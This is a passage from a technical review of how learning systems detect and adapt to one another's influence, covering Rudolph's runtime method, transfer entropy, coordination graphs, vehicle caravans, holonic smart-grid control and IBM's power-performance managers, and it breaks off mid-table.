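Rudolph's method measures whether a system's reward varies with a neighbour's settings. In the box, saw, camera and factory experiments, this was enough to conclude that the settings affected the reward, because every system drew its settings independently and at random. A system in normal operation repeats settings that have worked well, and Rudolph warns that the settings two systems repeat can coincide even if neither system affects the other.

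### What random settings rule out

If a setting and a reward vary together, the setting may affect the reward, the reward may affect the setting, something else may affect both, or it may be a coincidence. When a random number generator picks the setting, neither the reward nor any outside cause can affect the choice, and enough samples make a coincidence very unlikely. The only explanation left is that the setting affects the reward.

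Rudolph gives an example of how habits can mislead the method. Systems A and B each alternate between settings 1 and 2 at every step. A earns 0.5 with setting 1 and 0.8 with setting 2, whatever B does. B's setting therefore correlates perfectly with A's reward, and the mutual information is 1 bit, compared with 0.31 bits for the real influence in the box problem.

Conditioning on A's own setting would reduce this to 0. But the result would also be 0 if B's setting determined A's reward and A's own setting did nothing. The two settings always change together, so no statistic can separate these cases unless someone changes one setting without the other.

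Rudolph notes that the measurement works again if one system sometimes fails to switch, at random, though it may take a while. Suppose A skips one switch in ten on average. The systems then alternate between about ten steps in phase and about ten out of phase. The correlation averages out to zero, but A learns only about as much from 900 steps as from 100 independent ones. Rudolph's notional system chooses afresh at every step, so it produces smaller chance correlations. B would therefore score higher than the notional system about 80% of the time, instead of half the time, despite having no influence.

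*Causal Dynamic Resonance* (2025) reports a similar problem with a different measure. In a simulation, the measure wrongly linked two systems that behaved alike. Only one of them drove a third system, but the measure identified both as drivers. According to the paper, all measures of causality assume that the systems are not too similar or synchronised.

Systems' behaviour can also be correlated because of a common cause, such as the time of day. Suppose a cold store runs its cooling at full power during 90% of daytime hours and 10% of night-time hours. The power grid's forecasts also fail in 90% of daytime hours, because of clouds over solar panels, and in 10% of night-time hours. The cooling has no effect on the forecasts. If day and night are equally long, full cooling and failed forecasts still have a correlation of 0.64 and a mutual information of 0.32 bits, slightly more than the real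 influence produces in the box problem. Both values drop to 0 if the grid analyses day and night separately, but it must first identify the time of day as relevant.

### Using a learner's random actions

Rudolph's remedy relies on the random actions that many learning systems already take. A reinforcement learner comes to favour the actions that have brought the best rewards. If it always chose the best one it knew, it might never discover a better one, so it also has to explore. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, it takes a random action with a set probability, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the best action it knows. At a rate of 0.1, it acts at random in about one step in ten. Engineers often start the rate at 1 and lower it as the system learns.

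A system could measure influence using only the steps in which its neighbour explored, but this would discard most of the data. Rudolph therefore tested how much of the neighbour's habitual behaviour the data can include while the method still works.

It can matter which system explores. When A and B switch in step, random behaviour by either one breaks the pattern. But in the cold store example, only the cold store's random behaviour helps, because if the grid charged its battery at random, its forecasts would still fail mostly by day, when the cooling is usually on.

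### The camera experiment

Rudolph returned to the scene in which objects passed all around Cameras 1 and 2. Camera 2 could influence Camera 1, but Camera 3 was too far away to do so. Each camera now had 12 pan angles, three tilts and two zoom levels. At each step, a camera could move each of these settings by one notch or leave it alone.

Rudolph first had the cameras move entirely at random. All the measures reliably identified the influence of pan and zoom within 10,000 steps, and the influence of tilt within about 600. Even random moves have some regularity, because a camera can turn only 30° in one step, so its next direction depends on its last one.

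The cameras then used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The exploration rate started at 1 and fell by 10% every 10,000 steps until it reached 0.05. Camera 1 estimated the influences from the most recent 10,000 steps. Rudolph ran the experiment ten times and again checked whether Camera 2 scored higher than Camera 3, so guessing would have been right half the time.

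For pan, detection worked well over the first 50,000 steps, while at least about two thirds of the actions were random. After that, some measures gave the correct result in only about 80% of runs on average. Detection for tilt declined in a similar way, but much less and at lower exploration rates. Detection for zoom was far more sensitive to the loss of randomness and became unreliable.

Rudolph concludes that influencing systems can be identified precisely when 66% of actions are random. This fits the results for pan and tilt better than those for zoom. Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty, since random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. Continuous mutual information detected the influence of pan perfectly even at low exploration rates, although it had done worst in the box and factory experiments. Rudolph doesn't explain why, and one scene is weak evidence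 for preferring this measure.

The decline has two possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. The cameras' habits may have produced false correlations with Camera 3, or Camera 2 may have settled on a few directions and so provided less evidence of its real influence. The experiment also didn't test for false alarms, because one camera always had an influence and Camera 1 only had to rank the two. A system in use would have to decide whether any of its neighbours affects it.

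### The cost of acting at random

Taking two thirds of actions at random is impractical for most working systems. In the box problem, two robots that have both learned to push will move the box in 95% of steps if they explore at a rate of 0.05, but in only 44% at a rate of two thirds. For a power plant, random output could be dangerous as well as wasteful.

Rudolph's alternative is to discard habitual actions until the remaining samples are random enough. At an exploration rate of 0.05, a system would keep the 5% of steps that were random and half as many habitual ones, for a total of 7.5% of all steps. Collecting 10,000 samples would take about 133,000 steps. Cameras that take a step every second would need 37 hours instead of less than three. A power plant that changes its output every 15 minutes would need almost four years instead of 104 days.

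Such a long record may be out of date before it is complete. Rudolph assumes in the experiments that influences stay the same, but advises that systems keep re-estimating them from recent samples in case they change. Discarding samples also leaves some of the habit in the data. For example, a camera that usually points north will usually still point roughly north after a random one-notch turn.

The method also depends on other owners. Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019), in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration*, set out to handle systems whose ownership limits access and control, but their method still needs those systems' settings. They note that an outside observer could supply those settings. For example, the grid's meter can measure the plant's output, but it can't show which changes were random, so the grid would need the plant's owner to label the changes before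 it could discard the habitual ones.

### Methods that use the past

Other approaches need less random behaviour, but make assumptions of their own:

| Approach | What it tests | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rudolph's runtime method | Whether a neighbour's settings vary with a system's reward | The neighbour often acts at random |
| Granger causality | Whether a neighbour's past improves predictions based on the system's own past | No unmeasured common cause, stable behaviour and usually linear relations |
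| Transfer entropy | The same, for relations of any shape | No unmeasured common cause, stable behaviour and plenty of data |
| Small interventions | Whether the reward changes after a deliberate random change | Someone can safely change the neighbour's settings |
| Causal discovery | Which network of causes fits the data | Usually no unmeasured common causes, and no effects that cancel out |

Granger causality is named after the economist Clive Granger. To test whether the plant affects the grid, an engineer would predict the grid's next reward from its past rewards, then add the plant's past output and check whether the prediction improves. Transfer entropy uses mutual information for the same comparison. For a source X and a target Y, its simplest form is:

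T(X→Y) = I(Yₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Yₜ)

This measures, in bits, how much the source's current value helps predict the target's next value when the target's current value is already known.

When A and B switch in step, A's last reward already predicts its next one, so B adds no information and the transfer entropy is 0. It would be 0 even if B did determine A's reward. Transfer entropy can also miss immediate influences. If cameras draw new settings at random at every step, Camera 2's last direction doesn't help predict Camera 1's next reward, even though Camera 2's direction at that next step strongly affects it.

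Common causes can still look like influence. Full cooling at the cold store suggests that it is daytime, which helps to predict whether the grid's next forecast will fail. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) shows this error in a simulation where one variable drives two others. Ordinary transfer entropy wrongly linked the two driven variables. Conditioning on the driver as well revealed the common cause, but this works only if the data include every such driver.

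### Learning as a common cause

In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) found that learning can act as a common cause. Their agents learned to play one of two games, a social dilemma or a coordination race, over 12,000 rounds, and the agents' exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 by about round 7,800. They then paired agents from separate runs, so that neither could have influenced the other, and measured the transfer entropy between them.

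For each pair, the test shuffled one agent's actions 200 times and checked whether the real order gave a higher transfer entropy than nearly all the shuffled ones. It should raise a false alarm for about 5% of unconnected pairs, but it raised one for all 2,000 pairs in the social dilemma and for 1,999 of 2,000 in the coordination race.

The cause was the falling exploration rate. Both agents acted more randomly at first and more predictably later, so one agent's action indicated how far training had progressed, and therefore what the other was likely to do. Shuffling the whole series removed that information, which made the real order look different from the shuffled ones. Giving each agent its own schedule would not help, since both would still become more predictable over time.

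Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies: dropping the first 8,000 rounds, conditioning on the stage of training, and shuffling actions only within short blocks of time so that the shuffled series kept the same long-term drift. The table shows the resulting false-alarm rates.

| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per game | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination race, four learners |
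|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Condition on the stage of training | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks is the best general choice among the remedies, but none of them reached 5% when four learners played the social dilemma. When Papadopoulos and Psannis added artificial links of moderate strength to the social dilemma data, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of them and conditioning detected 58.0%. Shuffling within blocks is less suited to slow influences, because it treats slow change as part of the background. In a test with a gradual influence, it detected 43% of the links, while dropping the early rounds detected 57.5%.

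These experiments measured transfer entropy between actions, whereas Rudolph's method compares settings with rewards, but the same error could easily arise there. Camera 1's reward rises as it learns, while an unconnected camera that is also learning turns more often to the direction it has learned to favour. That reward and that direction would then vary together over a long record. Rudolph's notional system would show no such trend, so it would be a poor baseline. The camera experiment probably avoided most of this problem, because the exploration rate stayed constant for 10,000 steps at a time and Camera 1 used only the latest 10,000 steps.

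*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) also uses transfer entropy, to trace how a malicious instruction spreads between AI agents built on language models. It says one agent has "causal influence" on another if the first agent's activity helps to predict the second's beyond what the second's own history does. This is a weaker claim than saying that the first agent caused the second's behaviour. The method needs records of the agents' messages, shared memory and tool use, which separate owners might not want to provide.

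### Small deliberate changes

A system can also test for influence by making random changes. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) have a learning agent do this to find out which of its sensor readings its actions affect. The agent runs 80 trials of 200 steps with an ordinary pattern of movement and another 80 with completely random actions. For each reading, it tests whether the typical change over 1, 5 or 10 steps differs between the two sets, correcting for the number of readings tested.

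They tried this in 12 simulated settings, adding up to 100 irrelevant readings, some of which closely resembled the real ones. In 11 settings, the agent then learned its task about as well as one told which readings were relevant. In one robot-arm task, the agent scored 929 points with the readings the test selected and 12 with those selected using mutual information, compared with 925 for an agent given the correct readings.

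The test took 32,000 steps, and experimenting had to be safe at every one. Liu and colleagues note that physical machines would need a safe way to explore. Their method also assumes that causes keep the same effects throughout the test and that every trial starts under comparable conditions. Engineers can meet the second assumption by restarting a simulation, but they can't reset a power grid 160 times.

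Smaller changes would be safer, but their effects would take longer to detect. Suppose the plant raises its electrical output by 0.1 MW in a random half of all 15-minute intervals, while the grid already has a surplus. Each increase lowers the grid's reward by 0.1, and other causes vary the reward with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the intervals are otherwise independent, the grid needs about 800 of them, or just over eight days, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Halving the change would make the test four times as long. Small changes also reveal only local effects, so turning a camera by five degrees doesn't show what would happen if it faced the other way.

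Some recent methods make the changes in a learned model instead of the real system. *MAGIC* (2026) compares two predicted futures that differ only in one agent's action, and measures how much its teammates' futures differ. *MA-WAM* (2026) changes each agent's action in turn while keeping everything else in the model fixed. Using a model avoids disrupting the real system, but the results depend on the model. If the systems always switched together in the training data, the data doesn't show what happens when only one of them switches. *MAGIC* also gives its model the state of the whole system, which a separately owned plant or grid wouldn't have.

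### Causal discovery

Causal discovery programs analyse many variables together to try to reconstruct the network of causes behind them. A well-known example, the PC algorithm, starts by linking every pair of variables, then deletes a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or after conditioning on others. This can remove false links, such as the one between the cold store and the grid, if the time of day is among the variables.

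However, the PC algorithm would fail on the two-man saw. The right robot's action and the left robot's reward are independent when taken by themselves, so the algorithm would delete a real link at the first step. Like Rudolph's basic method, it can miss an influence that appears only in combination with something else.

Unmeasured causes are a harder problem for interwoven systems, since nobody has a full list of what to measure. Telcs, Kurbucz and Jakovác (2025) address how to detect such causes from the behaviour of observable variables.

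Researchers who work on adaptive systems are nevertheless taking up these methods. The conference that hosts the SISSY workshops included *A Roadmap for Causality Research in Complex Adaptive Systems* (2024). CRAFTER was presented at the self-adaptive software conference SEAMS (2026). It builds causal graphs of networks of connected devices to find out which components affect performance, and uses the graphs to decide how to adapt. Tomforde's group has worked on related questions. Goller (2024) studied how to measure self-adaptation and self-organisation, and *The Future Is Organic* (Nolte and Tomforde, 2025) reviewed ways for such systems to monitor their condition. Rudolph's dissertation left trials of influence detection on real systems to future work.

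A practical approach would probably combine these methods. The grid's operator could use its own meters and a passive measure to identify a few suspected influences, allowing for the time of day and for trends caused by learning. Small random changes to the plant's output could then confirm or rule out each one. The operator can do the first step alone, but only the plant's owner can make those changes.

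## Adapting to an influence once it is found

Once Camera 1 has detected that Camera 2's settings affect its reward, it needs a way to take them into account when choosing its own settings. Rudolph's solution is to add Camera 2's settings to the information Camera 1 uses to make decisions. Camera 1 keeps its own reward and learning method, and Camera 2 doesn't have to change.

An invented example shows the benefit. Suppose two cameras can each point north or south, and each earns 10 if both point north, 6 if both point south, and 0 otherwise. If Camera 2 points each way half the time and Camera 1 ignores it, Camera 1 does best by always pointing north, earning 5 on average. If Camera 1 can see Camera 2's direction and match it, it earns 8 on average.

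Matching also helps when both cameras are learning. Two cameras that ignore each other may settle on south, because a camera that turns north alone earns 0. If Camera 1 always matches Camera 2's direction, both earn 10 whenever Camera 2 tries north, so Camera 2 learns to prefer north.

### Q-learning with a larger table

Rudolph tested the idea with Q-learning, which keeps a table of values. Each value, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward the learner will collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. The state is what the learner knows about its situation, which in these experiments was at first only the camera's own pan, tilt and zoom. After every step, the learner corrects one value:

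new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × M − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward and M is the highest value in the table for the state the learner has just reached. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Rudolph used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 with three cameras. Suppose Q(s, a) is 10, the reward is 3 and M is 12. The new experience gives a value of 3 + 0.9 × 12 = 13.8, so the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 10 to 13.8, which gives 10.38.

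The cameras' 12 pan angles, three tilts and two zoom levels make 72 states, and the choice of raising, lowering or keeping each setting makes 27 actions. Adding a neighbour's settings multiplies the number of states:

| Settings in Camera 1's state | States | Table entries |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 72 | 1,944 |
| Its own and Camera 2's pan | 864 | 23,328 |
| Its own and all of Camera 2's | 5,184 | 139,968 |
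| Its own and all of two neighbours' | 373,248 | 10,077,696 |

In 250,000 steps, a learner could try each entry of the smallest table about 129 times on average, but each entry of the 139,968-entry table less than twice. With five neighbours, the table would have almost 4 trillion entries. Detecting influences first is worthwhile because a camera can then leave out neighbours that don't influence it.

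When Camera 1 adds Camera 2's pan to its table, each old state becomes 12 new ones, one for each direction Camera 2 can face. Camera 1 copies the old values into all 12, so it doesn't have to start learning again. If turning right was worth 10.38 in the old state, it starts at 10.38 in each new one. Further experience then separates the values where Camera 2's direction matters. Where it doesn't matter, the copies are already right, although each now receives only a share of the new experience.

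Some earlier methods limit this growth by adding the neighbour's information only in states where it matters. If Camera 2 mattered in 10 of Camera 1's 72 states, the full table would shrink from 139,968 entries to 21,114. But according to *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning*, one of these methods requires agents that are always willing to cooperate, and another requires agents that have already learned to act well alone.

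### Removing a mistaken link

Because detection can go wrong, Rudolph requires a neighbour's score to exceed the notional system's score by a fixed factor. After each round of measurement, a camera adds only the highest-ranked setting.

If Camera 1 still adds Camera 3's pan to its state by mistake, it can merge the 12 copies of each state by averaging their values. The formula in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning* omits the division by 12, presumably a slip, since the text calls for an average. As printed, it would turn twelve values of about 10 into about 120. A smaller problem is that a plain average counts all copies equally, even if Camera 3 nearly always points north and the copies for its other 11 directions hold old values. Weighting each copy by its number of visits would help.

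Knowing when to merge is harder, and Rudolph gives no rule for it. Rudolph did check whether detection still worked once Camera 2's settings were included in Camera 1's state. The results resembled those for independent learners, except that distance correlation and the maximal information coefficient did especially badly. Rudolph still used the maximal information coefficient in the experiments that added links at runtime, expecting other measures to do equally well.

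### Rewards with three and six cameras

In the three-camera scene, Rudolph compared three arrangements. When Camera 1 had all of Camera 2's settings from the start, the reward reached about 25 after 250,000 steps. When the cameras detected influences and added links at runtime, they reached a similar reward more slowly. Cameras that learned independently did clearly worse, with a reward that stayed below about 16, judging by the scale of the published graph. Copying values saved little time because Camera 2's settings mattered in every state.

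The six-camera scene was a better test of choosing partners. Pillars blocked some views, so only five of the 15 pairs could watch the same ground. Each camera could now move to any of its 72 alignments in one step, and Rudolph set γ to 0 because the cameras no longer had to plan a sequence of turns. Over ten runs, independent learners averaged a reward of about 2. They got stuck once exploration became rare, much like the two cameras that settle on south. Cameras that added links at runtime averaged above 3, and it made little difference whether they measured influence from 3,000 or 10,000 samples.

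Rudolph shows the links for only one run. After 200,000 steps, they connected exactly the five pairs of cameras with overlapping views. Some cameras had added all three of a neighbour's settings, and one had added only the pan setting.

These improvements are large, but they were measured against a weak baseline. Rudolph did not compare the method with another way of coordinating the cameras, and called the final behaviour optimal without reporting a separately calculated optimum.

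The time needed to run the method on real cameras would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Six cameras with three settings each need at most 90 dependency calculations per round, and 150,000 steps took about 1.9 hours on a desktop computer, including the simulation. Real cameras that take one step per second would need almost 42 hours for the same number of steps, and would act largely at random for much of that time.

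### Why the links cannot form a circle

To match Camera 2's direction, Camera 1 must know it before choosing its own. It can wait for a message or watch what Camera 2 does. But if Camera 2 is also waiting for Camera 1, neither will ever move. The same happens in a longer circle, where Camera 1 waits for Camera 2, Camera 2 for Camera 3 and Camera 3 for Camera 1. Rudolph therefore allows a new link only if it doesn't create a circle. Delayed influences don't cause this problem, because the neighbour's earlier setting is already known.

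The ban on links that form a circle matters because influence often runs both ways. When two cameras overlap, each one's choices affect the other's reward, yet only one can react to the other's current choice. Which one can react seems to depend on which link happens to rank first in the measurements. A mistaken link can also block a real one that would complete a circle. Checking for circles requires a list of all the links, and in a network with several owners, perhaps nobody has one.

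Cameras could avoid waiting by using each other's last settings, but this can fail when both react. If one points north and the other south, and each turns the way the other was last pointing, they will swap directions forever.

The six-camera scene was an easy case for the no-circle rule because its five pairs form a chain, 1–2–4–3–5–6, and the links in a chain can form a circle only if two neighbours wait for each other. Rudolph did not test a scene whose pairs form a ring.

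Even without a circle, the order of decisions can determine whether the systems find the best outcome. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three agents in a line and a shared reward. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. The reward is 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1. Suppose all three currently choose 1:

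- If agent 2 waits for agent 1, and agent 3 waits for agent 2, both can copy the choice before them. When agent 1 tries 0, the others follow, the reward rises to 2, and agent 1 learns to choose 0.
- If agents 1 and 3 choose first and agent 2 waits for both, the group can get stuck. When agent 1 alone tries 0, agent 3 still chooses 1, so the reward falls.

Ding and colleagues proved that agents deciding in order can't get stuck if each sees the choice of every earlier agent that directly interacts with it or with any later agent. In the line, deciding from one end to the other meets this condition with two links. If agents 1 and 3 decide first, agent 3 must also see agent 1's choice, even though the two don't interact directly.

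A ring also needs such extra links. If six systems decide in turn around a ring, the third, fourth and fifth must all observe the first one's choice. Rudolph's method provides no basis for adding these links, since it checks only for effects on a system's own reward.

The proof assumes a shared reward and agents that can see the full situation. In tests where the lines of influence formed stars, rings, trees and meshes, ordered agents found the best outcome, while independent ones often did not. The advantage was slight for nine simulated traffic signals that each observed only their own junction. *GCS* (2022) also learns the order.

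### Coordination graphs

In another approach, systems that influence one another in a circle coordinate by exchanging conditional plans before any of them decides. It uses a coordination graph, in which each node is an agent and each edge joins two agents whose choices have to fit together. The total payoff is the sum of the payoffs on the edges.

*Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, the paper that introduced these graphs, gives an example with four agents in a ring. Agent 4 interacts with agents 2 and 3. For every combination of their choices, agent 4 works out its best reply and the resulting payoff, and passes on this table. The other three can then solve a smaller problem without agent 4. After they have chosen, agent 4 looks up its reply. This procedure, called variable elimination, finds the best joint choice, but the tables can become very large. If each agent had 72 settings,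 agent 4's table would need 5,184 rows.

*Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006) uses smaller messages to find an approximate answer. In the north–south example, Camera 1 would send Camera 2 two numbers, 10 for north and 6 for south, and Camera 2 would choose north. In larger networks, agents repeat the exchange several times, and each message includes what the sender has received from its other neighbours.

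Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, combined such messages with neural networks that learn the payoffs. They note that the messages are guaranteed to settle only if the graph has no cycles, though a simple correction often makes them settle anyway. Their method can learn tasks in which acting alone brings a penalty. For example, suppose two hunters have cornered dangerous prey that they can catch only together. While both still act at random, attacking mostly leads to injury, so a learner that evaluates only its own action learns not to attack. A learner that stores a payoff for each pair of actions can learn that attacking together is good.

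Engineers often design the coordination graph by hand. In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to infer it instead. *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that influence detection could also supply it. That would remove Rudolph's no-circle restriction, but the systems would have to share much more than their settings.

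### How much access each method needs

Many current methods train agents together, using everyone's observations and a shared reward, and then let each act alone. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, argue that acting separately limits what such training can achieve. In their example, exactly two of five drones have to climb. If each climbs with a probability of 0.4, exactly two do so only 35% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because training could assign two particular drones to climb every time. Acting separately does limit the drones when the right choice depends on information that no single drone has.

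One method combines information about every agent's observations and available actions into a summary before any agent acts. The agents then all act at once, without waiting for each other's choices. The method succeeded in 80–95% of runs on standard coordination tasks, compared with 10–25% for other methods.

| Method | Needed for learning | Needed before each action | When influence runs both ways |
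|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph's added settings | The neighbour's settings | The neighbour's current choice | Only one system can react |
| Ordered decisions | A shared reward | Choices of certain earlier agents | Works with a suitable order and enough links |
| Coordination graph | A shared payoff, usually learned jointly | Messages about possible choices | Works, though circles can make the answer approximate |
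| Joint training, separate action | Everyone's observations and a shared reward | Nothing from other agents | Agents rely on what they learned together |
| Action-graph policy | Joint training on a shared reward | A summary covering all agents | Works without an order |

In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr go further and have agents coordinate the updates to their learned parameters as well as their actions. This deeper access is reasonable for robots that belong to one company, but a power plant's owner is unlikely to let the grid help retrain the plant's controller.

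Rudolph's method requires much less from the other system, since the grid's own meter is enough, but the grid then has to do all the adapting. The plant would take the grid's losses into account only if its owner accepted a reward that includes them.

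## Joining and negotiating with systems under other control

Rudolph's cameras adapt to a neighbour without its cooperation, but other kinds of coordination require it. A truck, for example, can't drive in the middle of a convoy unless the other vehicles make room.

### Joining a caravan of vehicles

In their 2021 review, Bellman and colleagues describe five tasks in which a new system joins a team that is already at work. One is joining a moving caravan of vehicles, and the others are joining a game, a search, a research project and a surveillance system. The caravan is dangerous because its vehicles carry heavy loads at speed. A newcomer has to learn several things:

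- Roles: the first and last vehicles set the pace and clear the road, and the others keep their places. A supervisor, on the road or remote, may control who enters and leaves.
- Capabilities: each role requires a certain speed, acceleration and carrying capacity.
- Rules: these state what a vehicle in each position must, may and must not do.
- Timing: the newcomer has only a short time to reach the gap that the others open, which limits how much it can calculate first.
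- Failures: the team needs plans for flat tyres, obstacles, breakdowns and hailstorms. Bellman and colleagues call these plans "failouts".

The caravan must also know what the newcomer can do. In an invented example, a caravan travels at 80 km/h and a truck approaches on a slip road at 60 km/h. If the truck accelerates at 0.5 m/s², it needs 11 seconds to match the caravan's speed and falls back 31 metres while doing so, so it should start accelerating 31 metres ahead of its gap. With a load heavy enough to halve its acceleration, it would fall back 62 metres. If the caravan had planned for the lighter load, the truck would end up 31 metres behind its gap, where another vehicle may be driving.

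Bellman and colleagues assume that someone has usually specified the roles and required capabilities in advance. This makes the caravan an easier case than the power plant and the grid, which never formed a team and have no roles to learn.

### Learning about a partner by experiment

A newcomer may describe itself incorrectly. Suppose the truck's description gives its maximum braking as 5 m/s², but its brakes are worn and it can reach only 4 m/s². It would need 62 metres to stop from 80 km/h instead of 49. If it follows 10 metres behind a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s², it will hit that vehicle in an emergency stop, even if it reacts instantly.

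Systems can find such errors through active experimentation, deliberately trying out their own abilities and those of their partners. Bellman, Nelson and Landauer argue in *Active Experimentation and Computational Reflection for Design and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* that current design and testing methods are slow and expensive but may still not guarantee trustworthy behaviour in unexpected conditions. The 2021 review gives two examples. Neighbouring cameras could all turn towards an artificial flash of light to work out their relative positions. A vehicle could wait for a caravan going its way and learn from the result whether waiting is worthwhile.

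Both sides can agree on such a test, so the grid, for example, could identify which of the plant's changes were deliberate. But an announced test gives the plant's owner a chance to run the plant more carefully than usual.

Safety limits what the systems can try. Gentle braking wouldn't reveal the truck's worn brakes, because they fall short only in an emergency stop, which would be unsafe to test in the middle of a caravan. In 2018 Bellman and colleagues called for experiments in a semi-controlled environment, perhaps with separate components that monitor safety throughout. The 2021 review proposes "integration playgrounds", safe spaces where systems can study one another and try new combinations.

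Landauer and Bellman propose carrying out these experiments with computational reflection, a program's ability to examine and reason about its own parts and behaviour. They implement reflection with Wrappings, the explicit descriptions of components mentioned earlier (Landauer and Bellman, 2015, *System Development at Run Time*). Their "brain patch" service assigns a reflective agent to every new system. The agent communicates with the system, observes it, experiments with it and compares its abilities with the team's current needs. For the truck, the agent could request the braking figure, arrange an emergency stop on a closed track and then recommend a longer gap.

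Researchers have tested little of this. *System of Systems Integration Also Includes Hardware Integration* (Nelson, Landauer and colleagues, 2015) offers what its subtitle calls a "small demonstration" of reflection for hardware. The 2021 review describes robotic cars at California State Polytechnic University in Pomona that sometimes tracked a ball well and sometimes badly. The developers eventually realised that wind was blowing the light ball off course, and none of the cars' many sensors measured wind. With more experiments, the cars might have detected that their predictions were unreliable, but not why. The review gives no figures for how accurately a reflective agent can assess a newcomer.

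### Finding out whether goals really conflict

Even when two systems know what each other can do, their goals may seem to conflict. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (2019) proposes that two agents resolve this in stages, revealing more at each one. They first share information, since one may have seen something the other missed. If the conflict remains, they share parts of their plans, and then their goals. They negotiate over which goals to meet only if some are still incompatible.

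In this last stage, the method gives every combination of goals a value and picks the most valuable one that the agents can achieve together. In the paper's example, both agents give the highest priority to avoiding a collision. The agreed strategy avoids a collision and also lets one agent go fast.

Revealing as little as necessary suits systems with different owners, but the final stage needs a common scale of value. Suppose keeping its speed is worth 5 to the caravan, and joining immediately is worth 3 to the truck. If only one is possible, the truck waits. But if the truck's owner can set its values, the owner could enter 8 instead of 3, and the truck would join immediately.

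### Houses that accept goals from a district

*Goal-oriented Holonics for Complex System (Self-)Integration* (Diaconescu, Frey and colleagues, 2016) sets out the holonic design mentioned earlier. Each unit, or holon, is both a whole with its own parts and a part of something larger. A house, for example, contains appliances and belongs to a district. Holons send one another goals as requests and reply to them, so a district can send a house a request to use less power without having information about its appliances.

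The 2016 paper supports its argument with examples of existing systems. Frey, Diaconescu and colleagues had already simulated a similar design in *A Generic Holonic Control Architecture for Heterogeneous Multi-Scale and Multi-Objective Smart Micro-Grids* (2014). They define a goal by a condition, the part of the system it covers and the time when it applies. For example, a goal might require a house to use between 1 and 2 kW, measured every tenth of a second.

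A controller can translate a goal, for example by turning "comfort" into a temperature and then into a power level. It can also split a goal, for example by dividing a district's power limit among its houses. When the district's request conflicts with what the residents want, the house's controller resolves the conflict before it passes a goal on to the appliances. It may also accept or decline the request without revealing anything about the household.

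The simulated house had six rooms, six 200 W heaters and five lamps. The appliances posted their expected consumption on a shared schedule and adjusted to what they found there. Frey and colleagues put the house through three situations:

- The house had a limit of 800 W, and residents switched on several lamps that they did not allow the system to dim. The heaters used less, so the house stayed within its limit.
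- The district asked for a reduction, and the house's controller lowered the limit to 200 W, enough for one heater at a time. The heaters took turns and kept average consumption close to the limit.
- With the limit back at 800 W, a cold spell made the heaters run more often while inflexible lamps were on. The residents had set a minimum temperature, so the house exceeded its limit.

In a second test, an administrator lowered the power limit in steps for a district with eight such houses. The houses kept to the limit until about 800 seconds into the run, when it became too low for them.

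Frey and colleagues say that these results suggest the architecture is feasible but do not validate it. The same team designed the controllers at both levels, and no house gave the district false information. A test with one house also can't show how the district would cope with a real cold spell. Letting one house exceed its limit respects its residents and does little harm, but a real cold spell reaches every house at once, so they could all exceed their limits when the grid has the least power to spare.

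A system can promise not to do certain things instead of accepting a goal. In their 2018 overview, Bellman and colleagues mention a 2017 proposal by Landauer and Bellman for systems to negotiate such restrictions. The plant, for instance, might promise not to raise its electrical output by more than 0.2 MW in any 15 minutes. The grid could check this with its own meter, and the plant's owner wouldn't have to reveal how the plant works.

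Restrictions could also set the limits on each system's reactions that a small-gain test requires. For example, the owners of the two room controllers described earlier could agree to keep the cross-effects below 0.5, which would make the pair stable.

### IBM's performance and power managers

An IBM study shows how much sharing a single piece of information can achieve. In *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007) connected two existing IBM products on one web server. One, a performance manager, limits how many requests the server handles at once. The other, a power manager, keeps the server below a power cap by slowing its processor.

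The processor's speed and workload swung up and down throughout a run of almost three hours, although the two managers should have settled down quickly under a constant load and a fixed cap of 100 W. The performance manager calculated how much processing each request needed as if the processor always ran at its full 3,000 MHz. If the processor actually ran at 1,500 MHz and was 80% busy with ten requests a second, each request would need 120 million processor cycles, but the performance manager would calculate 240 million. Because its estimates were too high, it admitted fewer requests, so power use fell and the power manager raised the processor's speed. The estimates then came down, the performance manager admitted more requests, and the process repeated.

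Kephart and colleagues stopped the swings by sending the processor's actual speed to the performance manager. They then let the power manager vary the cap to get the best value of a joint utility:

utility = U − ε × power in watts

Here U is 1 if the average response time is at most one second, and falls by 0.1 for every further tenth of a second. The administrator chooses ε, which sets the value of saving power. Saving 10 W is worth a delay of a tenth of a second beyond the target at ε = 0.01, and half a second at ε = 0.05.

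The researchers designed one policy by hand for setting the cap and trained two others with reinforcement learning. They ran each for about ten hours under the same changing load.

| Policy | ε | Average power | Saving |
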